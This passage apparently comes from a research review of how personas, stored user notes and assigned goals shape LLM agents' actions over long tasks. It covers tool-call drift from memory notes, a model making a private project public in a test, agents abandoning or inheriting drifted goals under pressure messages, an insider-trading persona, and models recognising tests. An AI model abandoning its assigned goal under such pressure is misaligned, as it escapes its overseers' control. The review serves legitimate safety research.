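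One follow-up suggests that some personas affect actions more reliably than others because their descriptions closely match the available actions. The sociable persona's description used the words "conversation" and "discussion", which closely match the game's option to talk. Wang and colleagues replaced them with abstract phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". The correlation between the persona's behaviour in one game and in another then fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The agent still talked more than average in every game, but by less than half the previous margin. The new wording was also more obscure, which may explain part of the decline.

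For the cautious engineer, this suggests that "run the tests after every edit" may change tool calls more than "be cautious" does. But the testing instruction doesn't cover other precautions, such as backing up a file before deleting it. Direct instructions also had limits. When Wang and colleagues told agents to make at least 60% of their actions one particular kind, that kind increased in eight of nine cases, but its share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

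### A user's trait in a tool call

Many agents keep notes about their users from one session to the next. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested whether notes about a user's private habits affect the agent's tool calls in work tasks. The notes might describe the user as impatient or thrifty, but nobody tells the agent to act that way.

In one scenario, a stored note records that the user skims novels. The user then asks the agent to merge a large set of products into a live catalogue. The merge tool's "validation_mode" argument sets how thoroughly it checks the data, and it should be "comprehensive" for a change this large. The agent picks the right tool, but because of the note it enters "quick", treating a reading habit as a preference about data checks. Errors that a full check would have caught could then reach the live catalogue.

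The benchmark, MEMDRIFT, contains 105 scenarios across seven professional fields and five tendencies: impatience, thrift, minimalism, tolerance of risk and self-reliance. Each model made the same call with no notes, with neutral notes about the user's life and with notes that described the tendency. The researchers then counted the share of critical arguments that changed from their value without notes to a worse one. They define drift as the difference between the two kinds of notes:

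Δ = share made worse with trait notes − share made worse with neutral notes

For example, if a tool has four critical arguments and the trait notes make two of them worse while the neutral notes make none worse, Δ is 0.5. Δ is similar to the trait effect for a single call. It uses neutral notes as the baseline to exclude any effect of personal information merely being present.

In all eight models, the trait notes made between 38% and 83% of critical arguments worse, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. In a separate test, telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant notes lowered the share of worsened arguments from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral notes.

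These rates describe a worst case. A language model revised each scenario over four attempts to increase drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the attempt with the most. Some notes also shared words with the tool's options. When Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario notes written for another one, with no such overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. Real tools are vulnerable as well. An automated scan flagged 10% of 6,062 public tools as having arguments of this kind, and the same tuning produced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, against 3 of 50 others. In one test, notes about a risk-tolerant user led the model to make a private code project public, although it was subject to health privacy law. (The researchers only copied the tools' descriptions, so no real project was exposed.)

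According to the instructions for tuning the scenarios, pilot runs showed that no note about the user could override a request that stated its quality requirements too plainly. The final requests therefore only implied the right value. This fits the view that a trait affects only the arguments that the request leaves open. A developer can reduce the trait's influence by stating the important values explicitly.

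Some evidence also suggests that notes about a user and instructions to an agent work in similar ways. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trait notes moved internal activations in the same direction as explicit instructions to let that tendency guide every tool call. An agent told to be impatient might therefore choose "quick" for much the same reason as one that reads about an impatient user. Notes about an impatient user might also weaken an instruction to be cautious, though the study did not combine the two. Every test was a single tool call in one turn, so the study can't show whether the notes would have more or less influence at the two-hundredth call.

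### Risk in answers and in choices

Personal notes changed tool calls in MEMDRIFT, but in *The Personality Illusion*, personas strongly changed questionnaire answers and barely changed behaviour. Such gaps between answers and behaviour may arise because questionnaires and tasks use different prompts, which could bring out the trait to different degrees. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by adding the same steering vector at the same strength in both settings.

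Two tasks from psychology measured the choices of four small open-weight models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon. Going further brings a larger reward but a greater risk of loss. Two questionnaires measured what the models reported about themselves. An effect counted only if it was much larger than the effects of random vectors.

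The results depended on how the researchers had built the vector. Each count covers combinations of method, model and test:

| Basis of the steering vector | Changed questionnaire answers | Changed choices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person or a Big Five profile | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Instructions to take risks in a particular task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |
| The model's own choices in a task | Weakly and inconsistently | 16 of 16 |

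Steering vectors based on trait descriptions made the models describe themselves as greater risk-takers, but their choices stayed within the range that random vectors produced. Stronger steering did not change this. The different prompts for the questionnaire and the task therefore can't be the only reason the models' self-descriptions and choices differ.

Vectors based on the model's own choices worked very well on the task they came from but kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. They seem to have captured how to play a particular game more than a general tendency to take risks. The task instructions also included cues about quantity, such as flipping "as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed these cues from the vectors, only 32% of the effect on choices remained.

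Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a vector that changed the models' choices with the reverse of one that changed their answers. In 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, the models reported more caution while making riskier choices, or less caution while making safer ones. So an agent could still appear cautious on a questionnaire halfway through a task when its actions have become reckless.

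The study's findings are limited for agents because it measured single decisions, using the probabilities that models gave to possible answers. It also used steering, though the researchers report a similar ranking of methods with prompts. Larger models may connect a description to a choice more reliably.

That could partly explain why trait prompts changed GPT-4o's to-do lists. The options may also matter. An extravert would obviously prefer to-do items such as "Meeting" and "Social Media", but it is less obvious how many cards someone described as a thrill-seeker would turn over. This fits the results from the investigation games, where the persona worked best when its wording matched an available action.

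### A hundred trading decisions

A limited search found no study that induces a trait in an agent, scores its actions step by step through a long task with tool use, and runs the same agent without the trait for comparison. The closest is *THEATRON*, which has a long series of choices and a version without a persona, but no tool use.

The benchmark replays 102 days of real prices, news and company filings for Apple or Tesla from the first half of 2025. Each day, the model chooses to buy, hold or sell, and it receives the result the next day. The system prompt describes a trader who is overconfident, is loss-averse or follows the crowd. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed five runs in each condition.

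With the plain persona descriptions, actions differed significantly from the version without a persona in all 24 comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini bought or sold Apple shares on 10% of days without a persona and on 61% as an overconfident trader. Across all models and both stocks, overconfidence raised trading by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. The crowd-following persona increased buying after a rise or selling after a fall by 32 to 67 points. The results were similar in a later period when Apple's price rose instead of falling.

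The researchers expected the loss-averse persona to make models hold more often after a loss than after a gain, but this happened in only two of eight cases, and neither was significant. The descriptions may explain why this persona differed from the other two. The overconfident trader has "a strong tendency to overtrade", and the crowd-follower buys when prices rise, so both descriptions come close to naming the action. The loss-averse trader is described as leaving positions early, but every position in this task lasted only one day, so it had no chance to do that.

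Some of the effects lasted to the end of the run, but in a rather crude form. As an overconfident trader, Gemini bought Tesla shares on all 102 days in all five runs, whether the price had risen or fallen. Without a persona, it bought on 24% of days. The trait had become a fixed habit that did not change with the news. GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem, inconsistency between runs. With the same prompts and prices, its five overconfident runs on Apple ended with returns between −27% and +12%.

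However, 102 decisions here are much less demanding than 102 steps of coding. Each prompt contained the persona, that day's information, the previous action and its result, and the total return so far, but not the earlier prompts and replies. The context therefore stayed short, and the persona was always close to the decision. The study also averaged behaviour over whole runs and did not report E(t) early and late, although it could be calculated from the recorded actions because both versions saw the same market.

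Two other studies offer partial evidence. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026), game characters with four contrasting personas kept their typical routines for 30 minutes, but they were controlled by a trained game policy, not a language model with a growing context. *PEPA* (2026) tested a robot agent with different personalities in identical situations, and the lazy version consistently favoured rest. This shows that the agent's choices differed at a given moment, but not whether they would still differ late in a long task.

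### First plans, single calls and late steps

The studies that measured actions fall at different points in a task:

| Point in the task | Study | Length | Effect on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan and order of work | Newsham and Prince | One day's to-do list | Clear for several traits, from the first choices |
| Single choice | Kocielnik and colleagues | One decision | None from trait descriptions |
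| Single tool call | Dabas and colleagues | One call | Large, in scenarios tuned to produce it |
| Short investigation | WUJI | 2 to 6 steps | More steps, but the prompt also taught a method |
| Short investigation | Wang and colleagues | Four stages, with context cleared between them | Present, but smaller than the effect of the story |
| Late step | *THEATRON* | 102 decisions in short contexts | Clear on average, with no comparison of early and late |

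The evidence is good enough to conclude that traits can change first plans and single tool calls as well as wording, but it doesn't show that every trait description changes every action. Effects were strongest where the description pointed to one of the available options and the task left the choice open.

There is little evidence on whether induced traits affect an agent's actions late in a task. Ding and colleagues scored tool calls deep in real coding sessions, and Zhao and colleagues found consistent working habits in real agent runs, but neither study induced a trait. In the studies that did induce a trait and saw actions change, the model read the trait description shortly before it acted. Late in a code repair task, a hundred thousand tokens of code and error logs may separate the description from the action.

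## Whether length or content weakens a trait

If an agent's caution has weakened by step 100, the cause could be the amount of text the model has read since the instruction, or the content of that text. One explanation is dilution, in which the instruction to be cautious has less influence as the context grows, whatever the added text contains. The other is that recent text leads the model to behave differently, in which case a short passage could weaken the trait as much as a long one. Every step of an ordinary run adds both length and content, so a weakening trait fits either explanation.

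If a longer context dilutes a trait, the trait should keep weakening as text accumulates, even if the text is only routine logs, and it should recover only when the context gets shorter. If content is responsible, the trait could weaken within a few steps and return when the work changes.

### How attention can dilute an instruction

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each new token, it gives every earlier token a relevance score, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to combine information from the earlier tokens. This process is called attention, and a model runs many copies of it in parallel, known as heads. If token j has score s_j, its weight is

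α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k), summed over all tokens k in the context

The system prompt's share of attention is the sum of the attention weights on its tokens. All the weights add up to 1, so each new token reduces that share unless the model scores the system prompt's tokens higher. If all tokens had the same score, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t other tokens would get P / (P + t) of the attention. A 1,000-token system prompt would then get half the attention after 1,000 more tokens, 10% after 9,000 and 1% after 99,000. Real models don't score all tokens equally, so they could keep attending to an important instruction in a very long context.

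In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts as a conversation goes on. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's latest message with a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as the rounds went on.

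The chatbot also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction. For example, a chatbot told to reply in French could start to sound joyful because its partner had been told to be joyful. The chatbot saw only its partner's messages, not its partner's system prompt, so this part of the change must come from their content.

Li and colleagues then measured the system prompt's share of attention in one head of a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The share fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply. If all tokens were weighted equally, the share would fall smoothly as tokens were added, so it seems to matter who wrote the text. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a model's own words resemble the text already in its context, while a user's words can be very different, but they prove this only for a simplified model. An agent's context grows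 largely through tool results, which also come from outside the model. Tool results might therefore reduce attention to the system prompt more than the agent's own notes do, but the study did not include tools.

The researchers acknowledge that they found only a correlation between falling attention and falling compliance. They also increased attention to the system prompt directly, by raising its share to a power below 1. A power of 0.5, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. This made Llama 2 70B follow its instruction better, but its score on a knowledge test fell somewhat. Extra attention could strengthen an instruction at any conversation length, so the result doesn't prove that lost attention had weakened it. In fact, the method worked best early in the conversation, while repeating the system prompt worked better later.

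### What later work says about length

Attention weights can also mislead, because trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token, which carries little information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) instead measured the trace that a prompt leaves in a model's activations. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written passage, and compared the activations at the same point in the passage. Any difference had to come from the prompts.

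In small trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in most layers. With an α of 0.6, ten times as much text leaves about a quarter of the difference. The size of the original difference did not affect the rate, and the difference between two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as the difference between two sentences that varied by one word.

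This is good evidence that dilution happens, but the test conditions were far from those of a working agent. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, the prompts were mostly ordinary sentences rather than instructions, and the passages ended at about 2,000 tokens. In the Qwen models, the decay slowed near the end of that range. Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost in proportion to 1/t, but this limit is too loose to be informative about trained models at the lengths tested.

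The fixed passage also prevented the carry-over described earlier, in which a model's own output sustains a trait. When Xiang tested free writing, the prompt's language was still detectable in the output.

Results from studies of behaviour are mixed. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in long conversations, models followed a constraint from the first turn less often as the conversation went on, even when it was the only one. This is consistent with dilution, but each turn also added new content. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that the number of tokens did not significantly predict drift among conversations in which the user kept pressing for changes. But the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an effect (odds ratio 4.66, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 47).

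Later experiments by Ding and colleagues give dilution less support. Most of their tests showed the model only about 30,000 characters of a coding session, but one showed it the full text up to each point. In that test, the drift gap changed by 0.01 over the session (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.18). Many times more text of the same kind therefore made no detectable difference, although the interval includes changes as large as the average gap across all their sessions, 0.165.

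They also tested whether their reminder to the model that it is an AI without preferences weakens as more messages follow it. With Claude Sonnet 5, they inserted the reminder and then asked their questions either immediately or after about 100 more messages from the session. For comparison, they inserted an exchange about unit conversions in the same format. The reminder's advantage over that exchange was 0.83 points immediately and 0.99 points after the extra messages, so it did not fade.

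The reminder's effect on output format did fade. Immediately after the reminder, Sonnet 5 met strict format requirements 95% of the time, compared with 82% without it. After the extra messages, it met them 85% of the time with the reminder and 82% without. The exchange about unit conversions improved formatting just as much at first, so the benefit probably came from having just read a short, tidy exchange. The statement about identity remained effective, but a vaguer instruction such as "be cautious" might not last as well.

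### Drift that settles at a level

A trait could also weaken for a while and then level off. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift tends to settle at a stable level instead of growing without limit. They tested three open models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, a model rewrote a passage under fixed rules for eight turns while the user's requests increasingly conflicted with those rules. In another, it played a customer with a goal and a behavioural profile who talked to a shop's or airline's agent.

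At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation. They used KL divergence (D), which is 0 when the probabilities match and increases as they differ. It fluctuated but did not keep rising. They then fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t + 1) − D(t) = a + b × D(t)

The expected change is zero when D equals −a/b, and they take this value as the level where drift settles. For Llama 3.1 70B, a was 15.5 and b was −1.05, so this level is 14.8. They interpret the negative b as a force that pulls the model back whenever it drifts too far.

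However, b would also be about −1 if there were no such force. If D were just a random number around a fixed average at every turn, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted line would slope downwards. In another fit, for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders of its goal, b was −2.44, which implies ever wider swings rather than settling. The conversations were probably too short to estimate the line well. The data support the simpler claim that divergence didn't grow steadily over eight or so turns.

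Using GPT-4.1 as the standard can also hide drift, because the distance between the two models can stay flat if the conversation pulls both in the same direction. Dongre and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 barely diverged from itself over ten turns, but their fit puts the level of that divergence at 1.8 without reminders.

A trait that fades early in a run may settle at a lower level rather than disappear. The study did not measure a trait effect, so it can't show whether this happens.

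### How recent text pulls a model

Recent text can weaken an instruction by contradicting it or by setting a different example. In *IHDec* (2026), models followed the system prompt least in longer conversations where the user contradicted it twice. The paper links this to the conversation history, which reinforces the format the user asked for. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a user tells a model to start every reply with the letter "o". The model complies once, then fails on the second and third turns. The paper attributes this to both irrelevant history and distracting content, but after one exchange there is little history to dilute the instruction.

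A model's own replies are also part of the content. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify 150 real conversations and found that models relied too heavily on their earlier replies in about 14% of turns. Most often, a model kept the content or style of an earlier answer after the user tried to correct it.

*The Assistant Axis* offers a way to track such changes inside a model. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they used five system prompts and 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for each answer and averaged them over the answers that showed the role. They did the same for the model's default behaviour. The axis is the difference between the default and the average role:

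axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across fully played roles

To place a new reply on the axis, they averaged its activations and measured how far the average pointed in this direction. A high value means the model is internally close to its default assistant.

They then ran the conversations described earlier, in which models stayed close to the default in coding and writing but moved away from it in therapy and philosophy. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever of three other models played the user. All the conversations had the same 15-turn limit, so length alone can't explain the difference.

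The researchers also tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis. They represented each message's meaning as a list of numbers and fitted a statistical model to predict the position of the next reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. Replies to requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits tended to fall near the default position, while replies to emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience tended to fall far from it.

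The paper concludes that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where it was before. If that is right, a persona's influence at any moment depends on what the model has just read, rather than fading gradually over the task. An agent has usually just read a file or an error log, so the work would pull a dramatic or flippant agent towards the default from the first steps. A later question about something else might bring the trait back.

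But the figures don't establish this. The prediction seems to have pooled conversations on all four subjects, and any one message from a therapy conversation is enough to identify its subject. The high R² could therefore come from the subject of the conversation and everything said so far. The low figure for movement fits this explanation, because messages within one conversation tend to be alike and are little help in predicting the next shift. A better test would keep the history the same and change only the last message.

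One example from the paper comes closer to an induced persona. A user told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved the model far from its default. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, and requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back towards the default. After several explanations, it was back in the default range, and it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions. The context only grew, so simple dilution can't explain why the model moved in both directions. But the return took several explanations, which suggests that the accumulated history matters as well as the latest message. This evidence is limited to a single conversation with an extreme persona.

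The main experiments used simulated users and gave the models no assigned trait or tools. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering. The axis reduces a model's character to one number, so two quite different personas can get the same score.

### Why coding seems both to preserve and to change a model's manner

These results appear to conflict with those of Ding and colleagues, who found that real coding sessions move many models away from the assistant's manner. The studies differ in several ways:

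| | *The Assistant Axis* | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Activations while the model replies about coding | Judge's score for answers to personal questions after coding |
| Compared with | The default assistant's usual range | The same model after filler text |
| Material | Up to 15 turns of chat, no tools | Excerpts from long sessions with tools |
| Author of the earlier replies | The model itself | Usually another model |
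| Llama 3.3 70B | Stays in range | Gap of −0.03 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Stays in range | Gap of +0.47 |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Llama 3.3 70B barely changed in either study. Qwen 3 32B stayed within the default range in coding chats but gave less assistant-like answers after each of the 57 real sessions.

The difference in session length probably doesn't explain Qwen's results, since the gap in the real sessions appeared early and did not grow. The difference in measures is a more likely explanation. A model can stay close to its default while it explains a bug and still answer "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" more personally afterwards. *The Assistant Axis* links questions like this, about a model's own experience, to positions far from the default. It also found slight movement during coding, but not enough to leave the default range.

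Qwen may also have copied another model's manner in the real sessions, whereas in the coding chats it wrote all the earlier replies itself. In the wider set of sessions, the same model drifted about twice as much with text from Claude Code as with text from Codex. This suggests that the kind of text matters, but it doesn't prove that the model copied the other's voice, because the sessions also differed in other ways.

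Ding and colleagues directly tested the link between the axis and the judge's scores. After a coding session, they pushed Qwen's activations back towards the default along the axis, but the judge's scores fell slightly instead of recovering. This suggests that the axis doesn't capture the manner the judge was scoring. The evidence is limited because they tried a few strengths in one model and changed a single layer, whereas activation capping, the method *The Assistant Axis* uses to keep a model near its default, worked only across several layers at once.

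The axis is also a poor way to detect whether a coding agent has stopped being cautious. *The Assistant Axis* repeated its analysis with traits in place of roles and found that "conscientious" and "methodical" were close to the default assistant. An agent could therefore stop testing its edits without moving far along the axis.

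## Whether pressure and feedback overturn a trait

A long task can also give an agent reasons to act against its trait. The shop's manager might send the cautious coding agent three messages about a missed deadline, or the agent's small, careful edits might keep failing the test. In the closest well-tested case, researchers give an agent a goal instead of a trait, then expose it to arguments for a different goal.

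A goal is a result to reach, such as the highest profit, and a researcher can usually check whether an action serves it. A trait is a way of acting that applies whatever the goal is. In the billing example, the goal is to fix the failing test, and caution affects how the agent does so. Someone can argue explicitly against a goal in an email, but pressure on caution is often indirect, such as a run of failures that makes checking seem like a waste of time. Experiments on goals therefore show how well an instruction withstands opposing text, but the results may not apply to traits.

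### A fund manager under pressure

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The fast-growing companies had high emissions, so the agent could not do both. Each quarter took several steps, in which the agent read the news and growth forecasts, looked up emissions, and bought or sold shares.

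In one test, the agent managed the fund for 30 quarters while receiving articles and emails that criticised its strategy. For example, a pension fund might write that the environmental policy was costing retirees money. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal, but once it started acting against that goal, it received articles praising the new direction.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with one without it:

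drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The researchers counted negative differences as zero and averaged the scores over 20 runs.

With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the models ended with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With the profit goal, the more capable models drifted more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Adding two sentences to the prompt nearly eliminated the drift. They told the agent that profit (or low emissions) was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the alternative completely.

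The high scores probably overstate the effect of pressure, because all the runs without pressure used the longer prompt. If a model read "maximize the profits" and chose from the first quarter to balance profit against emissions, it would score as if it had drifted. The scores also compare an agent under pressure with the same agent without pressure, rather than with an agent that lacks the goal, so they don't measure the effect of a trait.

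For the cautious engineer, the equivalent of the longer prompt would be "test every edit, even if someone asks you to hurry", which rules out giving in to the pressure.

While designing the experiment, Arike and colleagues noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by describing people the agent could help. Blunt demands worked less well. This fits the first view, in which the default assistant returns, but they did not measure the difference.

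### Returning to a goal after other work

In a second test, the researchers checked whether an agent could return to its goal after a long time spent on something else. The system prompt set low emissions as the goal but told the agent to maximise profit first, until the fund reached $5 billion. The researchers set in advance that the fund would reach this amount after 2 to 64 quarters (about 3,000 to 91,000 tokens on average). They then measured the agent's behaviour over the next 10 quarters, with and without hostile messages.

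All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, though to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, and it was slightly slow to sell its old shares only in the hardest conditions.

Agents were more likely to keep old investments that conflicted with the goal than to make new ones that did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought shares that fit the goal, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its high-emission shares it kept. A coding agent would be doing the same if, after a reminder to be cautious, it tested every new edit but never went back to its earlier untested ones.

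Further tests help separate the effect of length from that of content. In one, which covered profit phases of up to 32 quarters (about 39,000 tokens), the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and then applied pressure. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and rose only slightly with length. In another, they kept the fund's investments but cleared the context at the end of the profit phase. The length of that phase then made almost no difference. So the main cause seems to be the record of earlier profit-seeking, not the amount of text or the state of the fund.

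Arike and colleagues conclude that models copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, but their direct test gives weaker support for this. They replaced the agent's earlier outputs with meaningless sentences, and agents did worse the more of these sentences they had read. However, an agent that copies nonsense can't use its tools, which is scored as maximum drift. Most of the correlations between scores on this test and drift in the main experiment were also not statistically significant.

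Each model also had only one recorded profit phase, and all 20 runs at a given length continued from it, so an odd decision in that record could have affected every run. The models are old, too, and the researchers advise against using the test to compare newer ones because Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did so well on it.

### Newer models and another agent's mistakes

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from 2025. They scored each quarter separately, so that an agent could recover:

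drift in a quarter = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the goal − money serving the other goal) / total budget

The score is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal, 0.5 if it is evenly split and 1 if it all serves the other goal.

With profit as the goal, the newer models showed no drift over 30 quarters of pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini drifted with the same prompt, so the prompt's very explicit wording can't be the only reason the newer models didn't.

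But many of the newer models went wrong when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. The researchers chose a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the profit goal, gave the record to a newer model and let it continue for 10 quarters under pressure. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for low emissions instead. The table shows how six versions responded:

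| Model | Under pressure from the start | After taking over GPT-4o mini's run | After a change to its own system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | No drift | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | No drift | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No drift | Identifies the goal but follows it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No drift | Identifies the goal but follows it poorly | Usually adopts the new goal |
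| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No drift | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | No drift | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

("Thinking" versions reason at length before they act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking also kept the old goal after the change of prompt.)

The middle column depends on a single record from GPT-4o mini, and most models' results varied a lot across their 10 runs. A different record might have misled more models or fewer. Menon and colleagues also had newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had also gone through a 32-quarter phase with another goal. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. The others usually invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old shares, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had.

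The last column comes close to the experiment suggested earlier, in which a model with one instruction continues a record produced under another. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept following the record, although the system prompt now contained only the new goal. Paul recovered as soon as the harness restored his persona, but his context contained very little work. The fund manager's contained 15 quarters of purchases, all made for profit. Emails in the second phase also pushed the agent back towards profit, so the record was not the only pressure against the new prompt. Still, a developer who adds a line about caution halfway through a run can't assume the model will follow it.

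There is only poor evidence that models drift less when they give the system prompt more weight. Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and asked for low emissions in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all 10 runs. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it had continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the user, although it had switched goals without trouble when the system prompt changed.

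Inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to queue insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Of the models that took over a drifted run from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than running a fund and leaves less doubt about what the goal requires. Repairing a billing program is probably closer to running a fund in this respect.

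### Instructions that oppose a model's values

A model may also stop following an instruction because it conflicts with values from training. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested this with agents in OpenCode, an open-source coding harness. The agents had to add features to a program over several steps while following a system prompt constraint that put one value above another, such as efficiency above security. They were more likely to drift from constraints that opposed strongly held values, such as security and privacy, than from constraints that favoured them.

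If traits behave in the same way, pressure should affect the two ends of a trait differently. Telling an agent to be careful with customer data reinforces its training, so a rushed user may not change its behavior much. An agent told to work fast and not worry about security could return to its default as soon as it finds a reason to in the code. This is a prediction, because the study tested constraints on specific choices rather than traits.

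The emergency room results suggest that a conflict with values doesn't always lead to drift. Most people would object to putting insured patients first, and in the simulation, critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each time step they waited. Administrators also sent messages urging the agent to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models still kept insured patients at the front for 45 time steps, except Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. The models may have given the outcome less weight because the setting was obviously artificial. In some transcripts from the fund simulation, models identified the situation as a test.

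### Cooperation over ten rounds

Repeated games test a trait against feedback, since each round shows the agent the result of its last choice. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Three OpenAI models played 100 games of 10 rounds against simple programmed opponents, such as one that always cooperated, one that always defected and one that copied the model's previous move.

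The prompt gave the model a score from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits, with a short description, and told it to choose as someone with that personality would. It also listed the results of all earlier rounds. In the main test, the researchers set one trait to 1 or 5 and left the others at the model's self-reported levels.

Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With a score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated 0% of the time against every opponent, even one that cooperated every time. Sakai and colleagues report only averages over all 10 rounds, but an average of 0% means that the models never cooperated in any round, so the trait didn't fade. The description made this easy, since a score of 1 meant "highly competitive and skeptical" and putting self-interest first, which in this game is almost an instruction not to cooperate. As in the one-off bargaining described earlier, the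 trait also directly affected the choice that decided the result.

The trait effect could still shrink at the end of a game because the default model's behaviour changed. Without a personality in its prompt, GPT-5 usually cooperated with friendly opponents until the last round, then often defected. The disagreeable version often defected throughout the game.

High agreeableness is a better test of feedback, because an agreeable player has a good reason to stop cooperating when its opponent keeps defecting. With agreeableness set to 5, GPT-4o cooperated more with opponents that always defected or defected at random, and it earned less than with any other personality. GPT-5's cooperation with these opponents rose less. It may have started out trusting and changed its behaviour after the first losses, which would mean that feedback weakened the trait. It may also have been wary from the start,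 which would mean that the trait had little effect to begin with. The averages don't show which happened.

### Risk-taking over 180 rounds

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested a tendency to take or avoid risks over a much longer game. In each round, Llama 3.3 70B chose one of nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to 81 for location 9. A predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and a player who was attacked lost 10 points. The model had to learn the risks from experience. It played 120 rounds alone, then 60 with a partner, in which both players went to the midpoint of their two choices.

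A short persona formed the system prompt of every call, and the harness added a table of all earlier rounds. The bold persona, for example, leaned "toward the bolder option" when a choice involved risk. The researchers also ran agents without a persona. These are the results for the second half of the solo rounds:

| Persona | Average location | Difference from no persona | Rounds with an attack | Points per round |
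|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.26 | – | 24% | 11.6 |
| Cautious | 3.11 | −1.15 | 15% | 7.7 |
| Neutral | 4.45 | +0.19 | 27% | 12.1 |
| Bold | 7.18 | +2.92 | 58% | 14.7 |

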